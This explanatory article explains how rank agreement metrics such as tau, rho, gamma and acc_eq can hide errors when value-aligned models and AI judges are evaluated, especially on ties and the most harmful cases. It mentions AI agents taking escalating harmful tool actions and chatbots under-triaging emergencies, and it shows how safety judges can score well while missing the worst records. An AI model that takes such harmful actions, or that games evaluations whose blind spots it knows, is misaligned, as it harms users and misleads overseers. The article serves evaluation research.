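# What rank agreement metrics hide when evaluating value-aligned models

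## What does it mean for a model to rank things as people do?

Value alignment is the effort to make an AI system judge or act according to a chosen set of human values. A value-aligned model is one that its developers intend to behave this way, and only testing can show whether it does. In one common test, people and the model each rank the same *items* from worst to best, and researchers report how well the two orders agree. An item can be an act, an outcome, a response that a model wrote, or a record of what a system did. The people's ranking, called the *human ordering*, serves as the reference. A *rank agreement metric* is a number that measures how similar two orderings of the same items are, using order alone.

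Researchers usually test the morals of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, by comparing their verdicts with people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that they focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated ethical scenarios.

### From items to a number

A ranking evaluation has five steps: choose the items, collect human judgments, turn the judgments into an order, get the model's scores for the same items, and compute the agreement. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed all five. It used language models to estimate how much harm would follow if an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer to each of 15,000 test questions, then compared the models' order with people's.

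For the check, they drew 1,500 of the questions and arranged them in 1,500 sets of four. Three students from a pool of 25 judged each set. Each student marked the question where a wrong answer would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. This method, called best-worst scaling, is efficient because two marks give the order of every pair in the set except the middle two questions, or five pairs out of six.

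To get from scattered choices to one list, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item *i* a strength η and, in its basic form, takes the probability that *i* beats *j* to be

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(η_i) / (exp(η_i) + exp(η_j))

The fit finds the strengths that make the students' choices most probable, and sorting the questions by strength gives the human ordering. Because the sets overlap, the fit also ranks two questions that never appeared in the same set, using the questions that both were compared with.

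Language models from several companies made the same kind of choices, and their list had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the students' list. A correlation that high could arise merely because both lists rank medical questions as more important than trivia. To test this, Lei and colleagues divided the questions by source into 38 groups and randomly shuffled the models' scores within each group 9,999 times. No shuffle reached 0.71, so the two lists also agreed about individual questions within a source.

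Comparing a model's ranking with people's assumes that the model has a ranking, and sometimes it has none. A set of choices fits a ranking only if it is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on pairs of moral violations and measured the probability of each choice. Each model was given 12 sets of pairs, making 60 sets in all. The choices within each set fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets when the model only had to favor the consistent choice on every pair, but in only 8 when it had to give that choice a probability of at least 0.9. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. This ranking did not match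 any individual set. An agreement score computed on such averages can therefore look good even when the model did not follow the averaged ranking in any set.

### Three formulas

Suppose there are *n* items and neither list contains a tie (two items in the same place). Then there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is *concordant* if both lists put its two items in the same order and *discordant* if they put them in opposite orders. Write C and D for the two counts. Kendall's tau is

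τ = (C − D) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The rank correlation coefficient runs from +1 for identical lists to −1 for a complete reversal, and it averages zero for unrelated lists. Lists with ties need other versions of the formula, which the next section covers.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the order people prefer, C/(C + D). Without ties, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a tau of zero.

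Spearman's rho starts from positions. For each item, take the difference *d* between its position in one list and its position in the other, square it, and add up the squares:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

This equals the ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's *r*, computed on positions in place of scores. It also runs from −1 to +1.

### Six acts by hand

Here is a small invented case. People order six acts from most harmful (position 1) to least, and two models order the same acts.

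| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a town's water supply | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Burning down an empty house | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stealing a car | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Spreading a false rumor about a colleague | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cutting in line | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Arriving ten minutes late for lunch | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Six acts make 15 pairs. Model A reverses one pair, the last two acts, so C = 14, D = 1 and τ = 13/15 = 0.867. Each of those acts is one position out of place, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. Pairwise accuracy is 14/15, or 93.3%.

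Model B also gets one pair wrong and puts two acts one position out of place, so its scores are the same as Model A's (0.867, 0.943 and 93.3%). But Model A's error is about whether cutting in line is worse than being late, and few people would care. If a system acted on Model B's order and had to choose between the two worst acts, it would poison the water to spare the empty house. The formulas don't take into account where in the list a swap falls, so the scores can't distinguish the two models.

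Rho depends more than tau on how far an item moves. If a third model swapped three pairs of neighbors (first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth), and a fourth model moved the water poisoning from first to fourth and left the rest in order, each would have three discordant pairs and a tau of 0.6. Rho squares the distance each item moves, so it would be 0.829 for the third model and 0.657 for the fourth. But rho would also be 0.657 if the fourth model had instead moved the mildest act up three places.

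### Where researchers use these numbers

Researchers have correlated many kinds of moral judgment. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changes the context of 20 moral scenarios and ranks the resulting shifts in judgment, using rho to test whether the changes that move people's choices most also move the models' choices most.

In work with value surveys, the ranked items are often the values themselves. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-question survey that measures how much a person cares about each of 19 values, such as tradition, achievement or concern for others. One model then gave advice on a dilemma, and a second model rated how strongly the advice expressed each value. Rho measured the rank agreement between those ratings and the person's profile across the values that the dilemma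 raised. Untailored advice scored 0.131 on average, and the best tailoring method reached 0.522.

Whether a figure like that is high depends on how well people agree with one another. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated social media posts for the same 19 values. The language model GPT-4o agreed with a person at an average rho of 0.165, which is low, but two people agreed with each other at only 0.201.

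Reward models score responses as a stand-in for human judgment, and developers use them to select responses or train other models. Pairwise accuracy is the standard measure for these models, but a score of 70% can mean different things depending on how it is counted. In the benchmark RewardBench 2, most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats each such prompt as three separate comparisons, so random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives credit only when the model picks the good response out of all four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

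Researchers also use rank correlation to check AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' behavior. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a tool that provokes a suspect behavior in many scenarios and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of the behavior appears. They labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 candidate judges with their own labels. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with their labels most closely, with a rho of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Researchers compare judges with each other as well. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored 160 transcripts for compliance with harmful requests. One pair had a rho of 0.90, and the other two had 0.65 and 0.60.

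### Similarity, reward and harm in one experiment

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a learner whose representations are more like people's also learns their values faster and does less harm while learning. They described a learner's representations with a table of similarity scores, one for each pair of acts. They measured how human-like the representations were by the Spearman correlation (rho) between this table and the reference table. Because rho compared judgments of similarity, a perfect score would not have meant that the learner knew right from wrong.

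The learner then chose among ten acts out of fifty at each step, received a reward close to the chosen act's morality score, and updated its estimates. The researchers ran more than 2,300 simulations with three kinds of learner, corrupting the similarity table by varying amounts. They recorded the mean reward, the number of *non-optimal* actions (times the learner passed over the most moral act available), and the number of immoral actions. Counting the last two separately is useful because a learner that takes the second best of ten decent acts adds to the non-optimal count but may hurt nobody.

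Learners with more human-like representations tended to behave better on every measure. Depending on the learner, representational alignment had a rho of 0.647 to 0.750 with mean reward, −0.645 to −0.751 with non-optimal actions, and −0.696 to −0.798 with immoral actions. Wynn and colleagues then repeated the test with human ratings of 50 short act descriptions, where a score below 50 counted as immoral, and the pattern held for mean reward and immoral actions. When nine large language models replaced the learner, the correlations were in the same direction but weak (0.1 with reward, −0.16 with immoral actions). Those models hardly ever chose an immoral act, so there was little variation to correlate with alignment.

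### Why order appeals

A good reason to use rank metrics is that most people find it easier to say which of two harms is worse than to put a number on either. Lei and colleagues chose comparisons over scores for this reason, citing psychological research in which judgments of consequences depend on explicit comparison and shared reference points. The students in their study still often disagreed on the same question. But as the researchers pooled more of the students' choices, the human ranking came closer to the models' ranking, which suggests a common order beneath the noise in individual choices.

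Comparing order also removes the need for a shared scale. One rater may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and a model may use only the top half of the range. Epstein and colleagues chose Spearman's correlation partly because it removes these differences, and Wynn and colleagues preferred it to Pearson's because two similarity tables can have different scales and biases. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a perfect score means that the judge's ranking matches the reference, even if the gaps between its scores differ from those in the reference.

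Finally, one extreme score cannot dominate a rank correlation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* cites this robustness as a reason to use rho on a sample of only 20 scenarios. Suppose people score six acts 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for harm and a model gives the same scores, except that the worst act gets 100. Pearson's *r* drops from 1 to 0.68, while rho stays at 1. Tau is also robust, since moving a single item in a list of 100 can lower it by at most 0.04.

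The stability of rho is desirable if the 100 is a mistake, but if the worst act really is many times worse than the rest, rho does not reflect that the model got the size of the gap right. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using language models for ratings of words, explains more generally that Pearson's correlation gives more weight to extreme values, while Spearman's gives more weight to possibly small differences around the most common value. The guide recommends computing both.

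How much the loss matters depends on how someone will use the result. Order is enough for picking the better of two drafts. But the *Bloom* tool counts a behavior as present when a transcript scores 7 or more. If a judge scored three transcripts 2, 4 and 6 where people scored them 4, 6 and 8, it would rank them exactly as people did but miss the one case that people flagged. Gupta and colleagues therefore care more about whether the judge is right at the extremes than about whether it matches people over the whole range. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that Spearman's correlation "captures ordinal agreement but not magnitude", and they add a measure of how closely the relative weights of the values match.

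## What do ties do to the score?

The lists of acts in the previous section contained no ties, but harm ratings usually contain many. In a sample of ordinary requests or transcripts, most items are harmless and share the lowest score. Suppose people rate 100 transcripts for harm, giving 90 of them a zero and each of the other ten a different score above zero. The 90 harmless transcripts form 4,005 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so 81% of the pairs are ties. The ten harmful transcripts form 45 pairs among themselves, less than 1% of all pairs. The rule for tied pairs can therefore affect the score more than the model's judgments about serious harm do.

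### Four sources of ties

In the data a tie is just two equal numbers, but it can mean four different things.

The first reason for a tie is that the items are equally harmful. Two polite answers to a question about baking do no harm, so a rater is right to give both a zero.

Ties also come from a coarse scale. A rater who thinks one fraud somewhat worse than another may have to give both a 4 out of 5. Something similar happens in machine translation, where researchers have studied ties closely. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which annotators mark the errors in a translation, and the translation loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one. A translation with five minor errors then ties with one that has a single major error.

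Sometimes people cannot compare two items. A rater asked whether reading a friend's diary is worse than cheating on an exam may think that neither is worse, but also not think they are equally bad. Philosophers test for this by making one act slightly worse, for example by adding one more page of the diary. A rater who thought the acts were equally bad would now say that reading the diary is worse, so a rater who still can't answer did not mean that they were equal.

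Finally, an average can hide disagreement. If half the raters give an act a 1 and the other half give it a 7, its average is 4. That ties it with an act that everyone rates 4, even though no rater thought the two acts were equally bad.

### What each formula does with a tied pair

Once ties are possible, there are five kinds of pair. C and D still count the concordant and discordant pairs. Write H for the number of pairs that only the humans tie, M for those that only the model ties, B for those that both tie, and N for all the pairs together. Four common metrics are then

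τ-a = (C − D) / N

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + M))

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

acc_eq = (C + B) / N

| Metric | Only people tie the pair | Only the model ties the pair | Both tie the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | No credit, but the pair stays in the total | No credit, but the pair stays in the total | No credit, but the pair stays in the total |
| Tau-b | Pulls the score toward zero | Pulls the score toward zero | Left out |
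| Gamma | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Acc_eq | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Tau-a uses the formula from the previous section unchanged. Tied pairs still count in the total, so even a model that copies the human scores exactly can't reach 1. On the 100 transcripts, such a model would get 945/4,950, or 0.19.

Tau-b corrects this, so an exact copy gets 1. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes tau-b by default. But a model gains nothing directly by predicting a tie correctly, because the formula leaves out pairs that are tied in both rankings. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) notes that tau-b can therefore penalize a predicted tie but never reward one.

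Gamma, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, drops every tied pair. Pairwise accuracy, C/(C + D), does the same and equals (γ + 1)/2. A model can therefore do well on either metric by tying all pairs except those it is likely to order correctly. If it gave the worst of the 100 transcripts a 1 and the other 99 a 0, its gamma would be 1, but its tau-b would be 0.32.

Acc_eq is a pairwise accuracy measure that Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag proposed in 2023 for testing programs that score translations. It is the share of pairs, from 0 to 1, that the model and people either order the same way or both tie. A model therefore gets credit for giving two equally harmless items the same score, but when people tie most pairs, a model can also do well by giving every item the same score. A model that gave all 100 transcripts a zero would get 0.81. Its tau-a would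 be 0, and its tau-b and gamma would be undefined because both formulas would divide zero by zero.

Spearman's rho needs an adjustment too. Tied items share the average of the positions they would otherwise fill, so four items tied for positions 1 to 4 each get 2.5. Rho is still Pearson's correlation computed on the positions, but the shortcut formula that uses squared differences is no longer exact.

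### Six items and two scorers

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, who call gamma tau-13, illustrated the problem with six items. People score them [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]. One program, scorer 1, gives [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1], and another, scorer 2, gives [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Their example concerns translation, but the numbers could also represent harm, with four harmless items, one harmful item and one that is worse.

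Scorer 1 ties the four harmless items, as people did, but reverses the two harmful ones, so C = 8, D = 1 and B = 6. Scorer 2 correctly orders all nine pairs that people separated but also ranks the four harmless items, which people tied, so C = 9, D = 0 and H = 6.

| Metric | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Acc_eq | 0.93 | 0.60 |
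| Spearman's rho | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Which scorer looks better depends on the metric. Scorer 2 has a perfect gamma, scorer 1 has a much higher acc_eq, and their tau-b values are almost equal. But scorer 1 ranks the wrong item as most harmful.

Acc_eq is working as intended here. Scorer 2 gives different scores to items that people consider equal, and this could matter in practice. Its score for the fourth harmless item is only one point below its score for the first harmful one, so a content filter with a slightly low cutoff would block a harmless item. But acc_eq weights every pair equally, and there are six pairs of harmless items and only one pair of harmful items. Handling ties well therefore doesn't ensure that the metric reflects errors on harmful items. With many harmless items, it can make those errors harder to see, because most of a model's score comes from rating harmless items as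 harmless.

### Tie calibration

A new metric was needed because ties between human scores had become common in translation data. Ties made up 53% of the pairs of human scores in one 2022 English-to-German test set, and Perrella and colleagues report a low of 15% among the sets they examined. Ties had become common partly because translation systems had improved, and perfect translations all get the same top score. Ties between harm ratings should also become more common as models get safer and more of their transcripts get a zero.

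The programs that scored the translations varied much more than the people in how often they tied pairs. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that some tied fewer than 1% of pairs and others more than 80%. A program that can return any decimal number almost never gives two translations the same score, so acc_eq would count it wrong on nearly every pair that people tied. Likewise, a model that ordered the ten harmful transcripts perfectly and put them all above the other 90 would get an acc_eq of only 0.19 if it gave the harmless ones slightly different scores.

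To avoid this, the three researchers added a procedure called tie calibration, which treats small differences in a program's scores as ties. For each program it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold ε (epsilon), starting at zero.
2. Call a pair tied if the program's two scores differ by no more than ε.
3. Compute acc_eq with these ties.
4. Repeat with larger thresholds, and keep the one that gives the highest acc_eq.

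Only the differences that actually occur between the program's scores need testing, since no other threshold changes which pairs are tied.

Calibration works well if a program gives harmless items nearly equal scores. If scorer 2 had returned [0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 4, 5], a threshold of 0.3 would have tied only the four harmless items, and acc_eq would have risen from 0.60 to 1.

With scorer 2's actual scores, the result is worse. A threshold of 1 correctly ties three of the six harmless pairs but also ties two pairs that people separated. Acc_eq rises to 10/15, or 0.67. A threshold of 2 also gives 0.67, and larger ones give less. Both of the best thresholds tie the two harmful items, so calibration raises scorer 2's Acc_eq while removing its distinction between them, the only one that scorer 1 got wrong.

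The new ties also don't form a consistent ranking. At a threshold of 1, the items that scorer 2 rated 3 and 4 are tied, as are those rated 4 and 5, but those rated 3 and 5 are not. This is harmless if the aim is only to count correct pairs, but it means that a calibrated score describes separate pairwise judgments rather than a usable ranking.

### Objections to calibration

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag chose the threshold on the same test data they used to compare the programs. They argued that this was fair because every program got the same treatment. Perrella and colleagues showed that this practice favors programs with continuous scores over those that return only a few distinct values.

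They added random noise to the output of GEMBA-MQM, a scorer that uses GPT-4 and returns discrete scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. The noisy copy contained no new information about quality, so a fair comparison would have ranked it level with the original or below it. They did the same with MaTESe, another discrete scorer. Then they repeatedly removed pairs from a Chinese-to-English test set to vary the share of human ties, and recalibrated every scorer each time.

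When few human pairs were tied, the noisy copies clearly beat the originals. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the scorers compared, and the original second to last. A threshold near zero removes almost all of a continuous scorer's ties but leaves a discrete scorer's original ties in place. The best threshold for the two originals stayed at exactly zero until 39% of the human pairs were tied, while the continuous scorers' thresholds changed with the data.

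The threshold can be chosen on separate data, but the ranking of the scorers can then depend on how many ties that data contains. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test set for calibration and varied the share of ties in that portion. The ranking changed with the share, and the continuous scorers did worse when it differed much from the share in the remaining 80%. They still recommend separate data over the test set, because the two distributions are then at least not identical. They think it more promising to work out what a given difference in a scorer's output means and to fix in advance the range that counts as a tie.

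This matters for tests of values because language models can produce discrete scores, such as a judge's harm ratings from 1 to 10, or continuous ones, such as a reward model's decimal outputs. If researchers calibrate both models on the test set, the reward model may appear better merely because its threshold can fit the human ties more closely.

Calibration also doesn't account for the size of each difference. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), one of whom co-invented acc_eq, examine the consequences in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. For each category of translation error, they built a perfect detector that reported only errors of that kind, then measured how well it agreed with people's total scores. Under acc_eq, the detectors' scores correlated more strongly with how often each kind of error occurred (Spearman correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily annotators weighted it (0.30). A detector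 of frequent small errors could therefore score well, as could a model of harm that gets many trivial cases right.

Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, is Pearson's correlation between the human and program score differences across every pair of translations of the same text. The correlation with error weight rose to 0.74, and the correlation with frequency fell to 0.40. The measure needs no threshold, because a tie is a difference of zero and a program that reports a very small difference for a tied pair is penalized very little. With a single group of items, the measure equals the ordinary Pearson correlation, so on the six items above, scorer 1 would get 0.71 and scorer 2 would get 0.83.

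Dilanni and Deutsch also found that, in the 2023 English-to-German data, two further rounds of human annotation ranked fifth and eighth among the scorers under acc_eq, but first and second under the new measure. This favors the new measure if people judge translations better than programs do. However, the new measure has Pearson's usual sensitivity to extreme values.

### Later practice

Lavie and colleagues, who ran the 2025 contest for translation scorers at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), still used acc_eq despite these objections. They used it with tie calibration to judge scores for individual translations, as the organizers had in 2024. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar contest for spoken language, used tau-b instead.

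Another response is to stop ranking items that are all fine. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that automatic scorers are insensitive to small differences in quality, especially when the translations are good and similar, and turned to testing whether scorers can identify error-free translations. WMT (2026) added a task in which a system only has to determine whether a translation is error-free, meaning that annotators gave it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no errors.

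The organizers expected one answer to be much more common than the other, so they chose the Matthews correlation coefficient as the main measure. This is Pearson's correlation between two lists of yes-or-no answers, and tau-b gives the same value on such lists. A system that always gives the same answer has no defined correlation, and by convention it scores zero. The model that called all 100 transcripts harmless would score zero despite being right on 90 of them.

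### What to do with each kind of tie

When items really are equally harmful, the model should reproduce the tie. The cleanest way to test this is to check whether the model distinguishes harmless items from harmful ones and, separately, whether it puts the harmful ones in the right order. In the six-item example, both scorers can pass the first test perfectly, scorer 2 with a cutoff between 3 and 4. On the second, scorer 1 gets a tau of −1 and scorer 2 gets +1. Scorer 1's error, which affected only one pair in fifteen under acc_eq, now determines its whole score on the second test. With only two harmful items, tau means little, and a real test would need many more. Researchers should fix the cutoff before they see the test results, for the reason that Perrella and colleagues give.

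A tie from a coarse scale means that nobody recorded the order, so the evaluator should not mark the model wrong for ordering the pair. It's better to leave the pair out, as gamma does, or to collect more detail. A finer scale helps only if raters can use it consistently; otherwise it replaces ties with arbitrary differences. Showing raters several items together may help more. For its score-prediction task, WMT (2026) planned to show annotators three translations at a time while they scored them from 0 to 100. If the budget is limited, an evaluator of values should spend it on more detailed ratings at the harmful end of the scale. If arson and mass poisoning both get the highest score on a five-point scale, the tie hides a more important difference than ties among harmless acts do.

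A pair that no one compared is not a tie. Lei and colleagues used best-worst scaling, in which each student left the middle two questions of a set unordered, so their data don't show whether those two were equal.

When a tie comes from averaging over people who disagree, the evaluator should go back to the individual ratings. If both items average 4, for example, an even split between raters looks like consensus. One option is to compute the model's agreement with each person and then average the results, as Epstein and colleagues did for value ratings. Another is to compare the share of raters who chose each item as worse with the probability the model gives that choice. By this measure, a model that is 50% sure about an evenly split pair is right, and one that is 99% sure is overconfident.

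Scoring incomparable items as equal can produce contradictions. Suppose a rater can't compare cheating on an exam with reading ten pages of a friend's diary, or with reading twenty, but is sure that reading twenty pages is worse than reading ten. If the evaluator records the two incomparable pairs as ties, then ten pages and twenty pages both equal cheating, so they must equal each other, which contradicts the rater's third judgment. No list of scores can fit all three judgments, so a model would lose points under acc_eq however it answered.

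Raters should have separate answers for "equally bad" and "I can't compare these". The evaluator should leave pairs with the second answer out of the score and report how many there were, because high agreement on the remaining pairs means less if raters couldn't compare half of the original set. If the model has the same two answers available, the evaluator should score its use of "can't compare" separately. When a model has to choose between items that raters couldn't compare, the evaluator should accept either choice. That doesn't make the items equal. If one of them became slightly worse, a rater who had called them equal would want the model to avoid it, while a rater who couldn't compare them might still accept either.

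Whichever rule an evaluator adopts, publishing the five counts C, D, H, M and B takes almost no effort and lets readers compute tau-a, tau-b, gamma and acc_eq. The counts also show when a model ties every item in a difficult group, which could otherwise cause that group to drop out of an average unnoticed.

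## Can a model score well and still misjudge the most harmful cases?

A model can rate the ten worst items in a list of 1,000 as the ten safest and still get a tau of 0.96. In the six-act example, swapping the two worst acts lowered tau no more than swapping two trivial ones. In a longer list, such mistakes lower it even less, because the *harmful tail*, the small share of items that people judge most harmful, appears in only a small share of the pairs.

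### How much error the tail can hide

Suppose a list has *n* items and no ties, and a model moves the *k* most harmful items to the harmless end. The other items keep their order, and so do the *k* items among themselves. Each moved item is now on the wrong side of each of the *n* − *k* others, which makes *k*(*n* − *k*) discordant pairs. No other pair changes, so

τ = 1 − 4*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

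For rho, each moved item falls *n* − *k* positions and each of the others rises *k* positions. The squared differences add up to *k*(*n* − *k*)² + (*n* − *k*)*k*², which simplifies to *nk*(*n* − *k*), so

ρ = 1 − 6*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*² − 1)

In a long list, only the fraction of items that moved matters. If *f* is that fraction, then

τ ≈ 1 − 4*f*(1 − *f*)

ρ ≈ 1 − 6*f*(1 − *f*)

A model can rate the ten most harmful of 1,000 items as the safest and still score well on rank agreement. If it otherwise orders the items correctly, 9,900 of the 499,500 pairs are discordant, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.96, a Spearman's rho of 0.94 and a pairwise accuracy of 98%.

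| Share of items, the most harmful, rated safest | Tau | Rho | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.994 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0.960 | 0.941 | 98.0% |
| 2% | 0.922 | 0.882 | 96.1% |
| 5% | 0.810 | 0.715 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 0.640 | 0.460 | 82.0% |

The formula for tau can also be solved for *f*, to find the largest share of all items that could be the worst ones and still be rated safest by the model. Since 1 − 4*f*(1 − *f*) equals (1 − 2*f*)², this share is about (1 − √τ)/2, which is 2.6% for a tau of 0.9 and 5.3% for a tau of 0.8. A model with a tau of 0.8 on 1,000 items could therefore have rated the 50 worst items as the 50 safest.

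Much smaller errors can matter too. Suppose a model moves the ten most harmful items from positions 1–10 to positions 21–30, and a filter blocks the 20 items the model ranks as most harmful. The filter lets all ten through, yet tau is 0.999.

The pairs of items fall into three groups: pairs within the tail, pairs of one tail item and one other item, and pairs outside the tail. The overall tau is the average of the three groups' taus, weighted by their numbers of pairs. If the tail is a fraction *f* of a long list, the weights are about *f*², 2*f*(1 − *f*) and (1 − *f*)². When the tail is the worst 1%, about 0.01% of pairs are within it, about 2% compare a tail item with an item outside it, and the other 98% include none of the worst items.

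The model above misjudges the most harmful items, whereas a second model is only noisy. It puts the ten worst items in positions 1–10 in the correct order, but it reverses one in five of the pairs among the other 990.

| | Tail-blind model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Tau within the tail | 1 | 1 |
| Tau between the tail and the rest | −1 | 1 |
| Tau within the rest | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overall tau | 0.96 | 0.61 |

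A safety team with time to read only ten transcripts would find all ten of the worst with the noisy model and none with the tail-blind one. If the noisy model ordered the other 990 at random, the team would still find all ten, but the model's tau would average only 0.02. A later section covers metrics weighted toward the top, which are meant to correct this.

### Ordinary noise and the tail

The tail-blind model is an extreme case, since few models would order 990 items perfectly and the ten worst exactly backwards. But a model with no special weakness on the worst items can still miss many of them simply because its scores are imperfect.

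Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives an informal argument for this. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, their conscientiousness is probably close to average. Lewis estimates that around 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and some of them will also be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Their combined score is five, compared with about four for the most intelligent group, so the richest people are probably not the most intelligent.

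The same thing happens with harm if a model detects only some of what makes an act harmful. The acts in which it detects the most signs of harm will usually be bad, but the very worst acts will often also have much of what it misses. Lewis adds that the estimate remains the best guide available. An act that the model ranks first is still more likely to be the worst than one it ranks fiftieth.

Statisticians study this with *tail dependence*, which concerns the chance that an item extreme on one measure is also extreme on the other. For a share *u* of the items, define

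λ(*u*) = the chance that an item in the people's worst *u* is also in the model's worst *u*

The usual index is the limit of λ(*u*) as *u* shrinks to zero. It matters in finance, where large losses that occur together can ruin a firm. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) examines this limit for jointly normal scores, meaning that each set of scores follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an ellipse. If the correlation is positive but below 1, the limit is zero. Even a very good but imperfect model therefore becomes less likely to pick out the most extreme items as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter.

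The limit alone would give too bleak a picture, because the chance falls slowly. Furman and colleagues give an index from which the speed follows: for a correlation of *r*, λ(*u*) shrinks roughly like *u* raised to the power (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), apart from a slowly changing factor. For a correlation of 0.9, that power is only 0.05. Numerical integration gives these values for the same correlation, which corresponds to a rho of 0.89 and a tau of 0.71:

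| Share of items counted as extreme | Chance that an item in the people's tail is also in the model's |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| One in a million | 26% |

So with 1,000 items, the ten that the model ranks worst would include, on average, about five of the ten that people rank worst. But an item in people's worst 1% has a 93% chance of being in the model's worst 5%, so a reviewer who read the model's 50 worst items instead of its ten worst would find nearly all of the items that people rank worst.

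Real harm scores rarely follow a bell curve, but that matters less than it may seem. Tail dependence, like tau and rho, uses order alone, so stretching or squeezing either set of scores does not change it. What matters is whether agreement between the two orders is as close at the harmful end as elsewhere, and tau does not reveal this. A Clayton copula, a standard formula in statistics, describes two scores that agree closely at one end of the range and loosely at the other. Depending on which end is the harmful one, the same tau of 0.71 can go with very different results:

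| Pattern, each with a tau of 0.71 | People's worst 1% found in the model's worst 1% | People's worst 1% found in the model's worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Closest agreement at the harmful end | 87% | Over 99% |
| Jointly normal | 54% | 93% |
| Loosest agreement at the harmful end | 6% | 26% |

In the last row, agreement weakens gradually toward the harmful end, and a reviewer who read the 50 items the model ranked as most harmful would still miss about seven of the ten most harmful items. None of these patterns involves a contrived block of reversed items.

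### Judges that missed the top level

In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three AI judges grade 188 records of AI agents using software tools. The scale ran from 0, for no harmful effect, to 6, for a chain of harmful actions that grew worse from step to step. The levels between depended on factors such as whether the action could be undone and whether it affected anyone besides the user. The reference grades came from a program that applied written rules, so the study measured the judges' agreement with those rules rather than with people's judgments.

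The three judges had an ordinal Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The statistic counts larger gaps between grades more heavily. Yet all three graded every level 6 record as level 4, because they noticed the worst single action but not that the actions had escalated.

There were only three such records, too few to say how often judges would make this mistake, but they show how little it affects the score. By the program's grades, 94 of the 188 records were at level 0 and 79 were at level 4, so for 92% of the records the judges only had to recognize one of two levels far apart. If a judge had misgraded only those three records, its tau-b against the program would have been 0.99.

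The alpha of 0.91 was also a weak check on the top level because it measured only the judges' agreement with one another. When all three judges gave a level 6 record a 4, alpha counted this as perfect agreement. Alpha was still high, at 0.92, with the program added as a fourth rater, because the three records were such a small part of the sample.

The average error also hides the judges' leniency on the worst records. All three judges graded slightly too high on average, by 0.01 to 0.30 of a level, so this figure alone would make them look a little too cautious.

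A medical study had many more cases at the most urgent end of its scale. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and other lung conditions. A panel of clinicians had rated how urgently each patient needed care, on five levels, and fifty of the questions described emergencies.

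The researchers measured agreement on urgency with weighted kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance and can penalize larger disagreements more heavily. Agreement looked excellent, at 0.92 for ChatGPT-5.5, 0.89 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.84 for Grok 4.1. But the chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4, 8 and 11 of the 50 emergencies, respectively. For each chatbot, more than half of such mistakes were in the third of the questions where delay was most dangerous.

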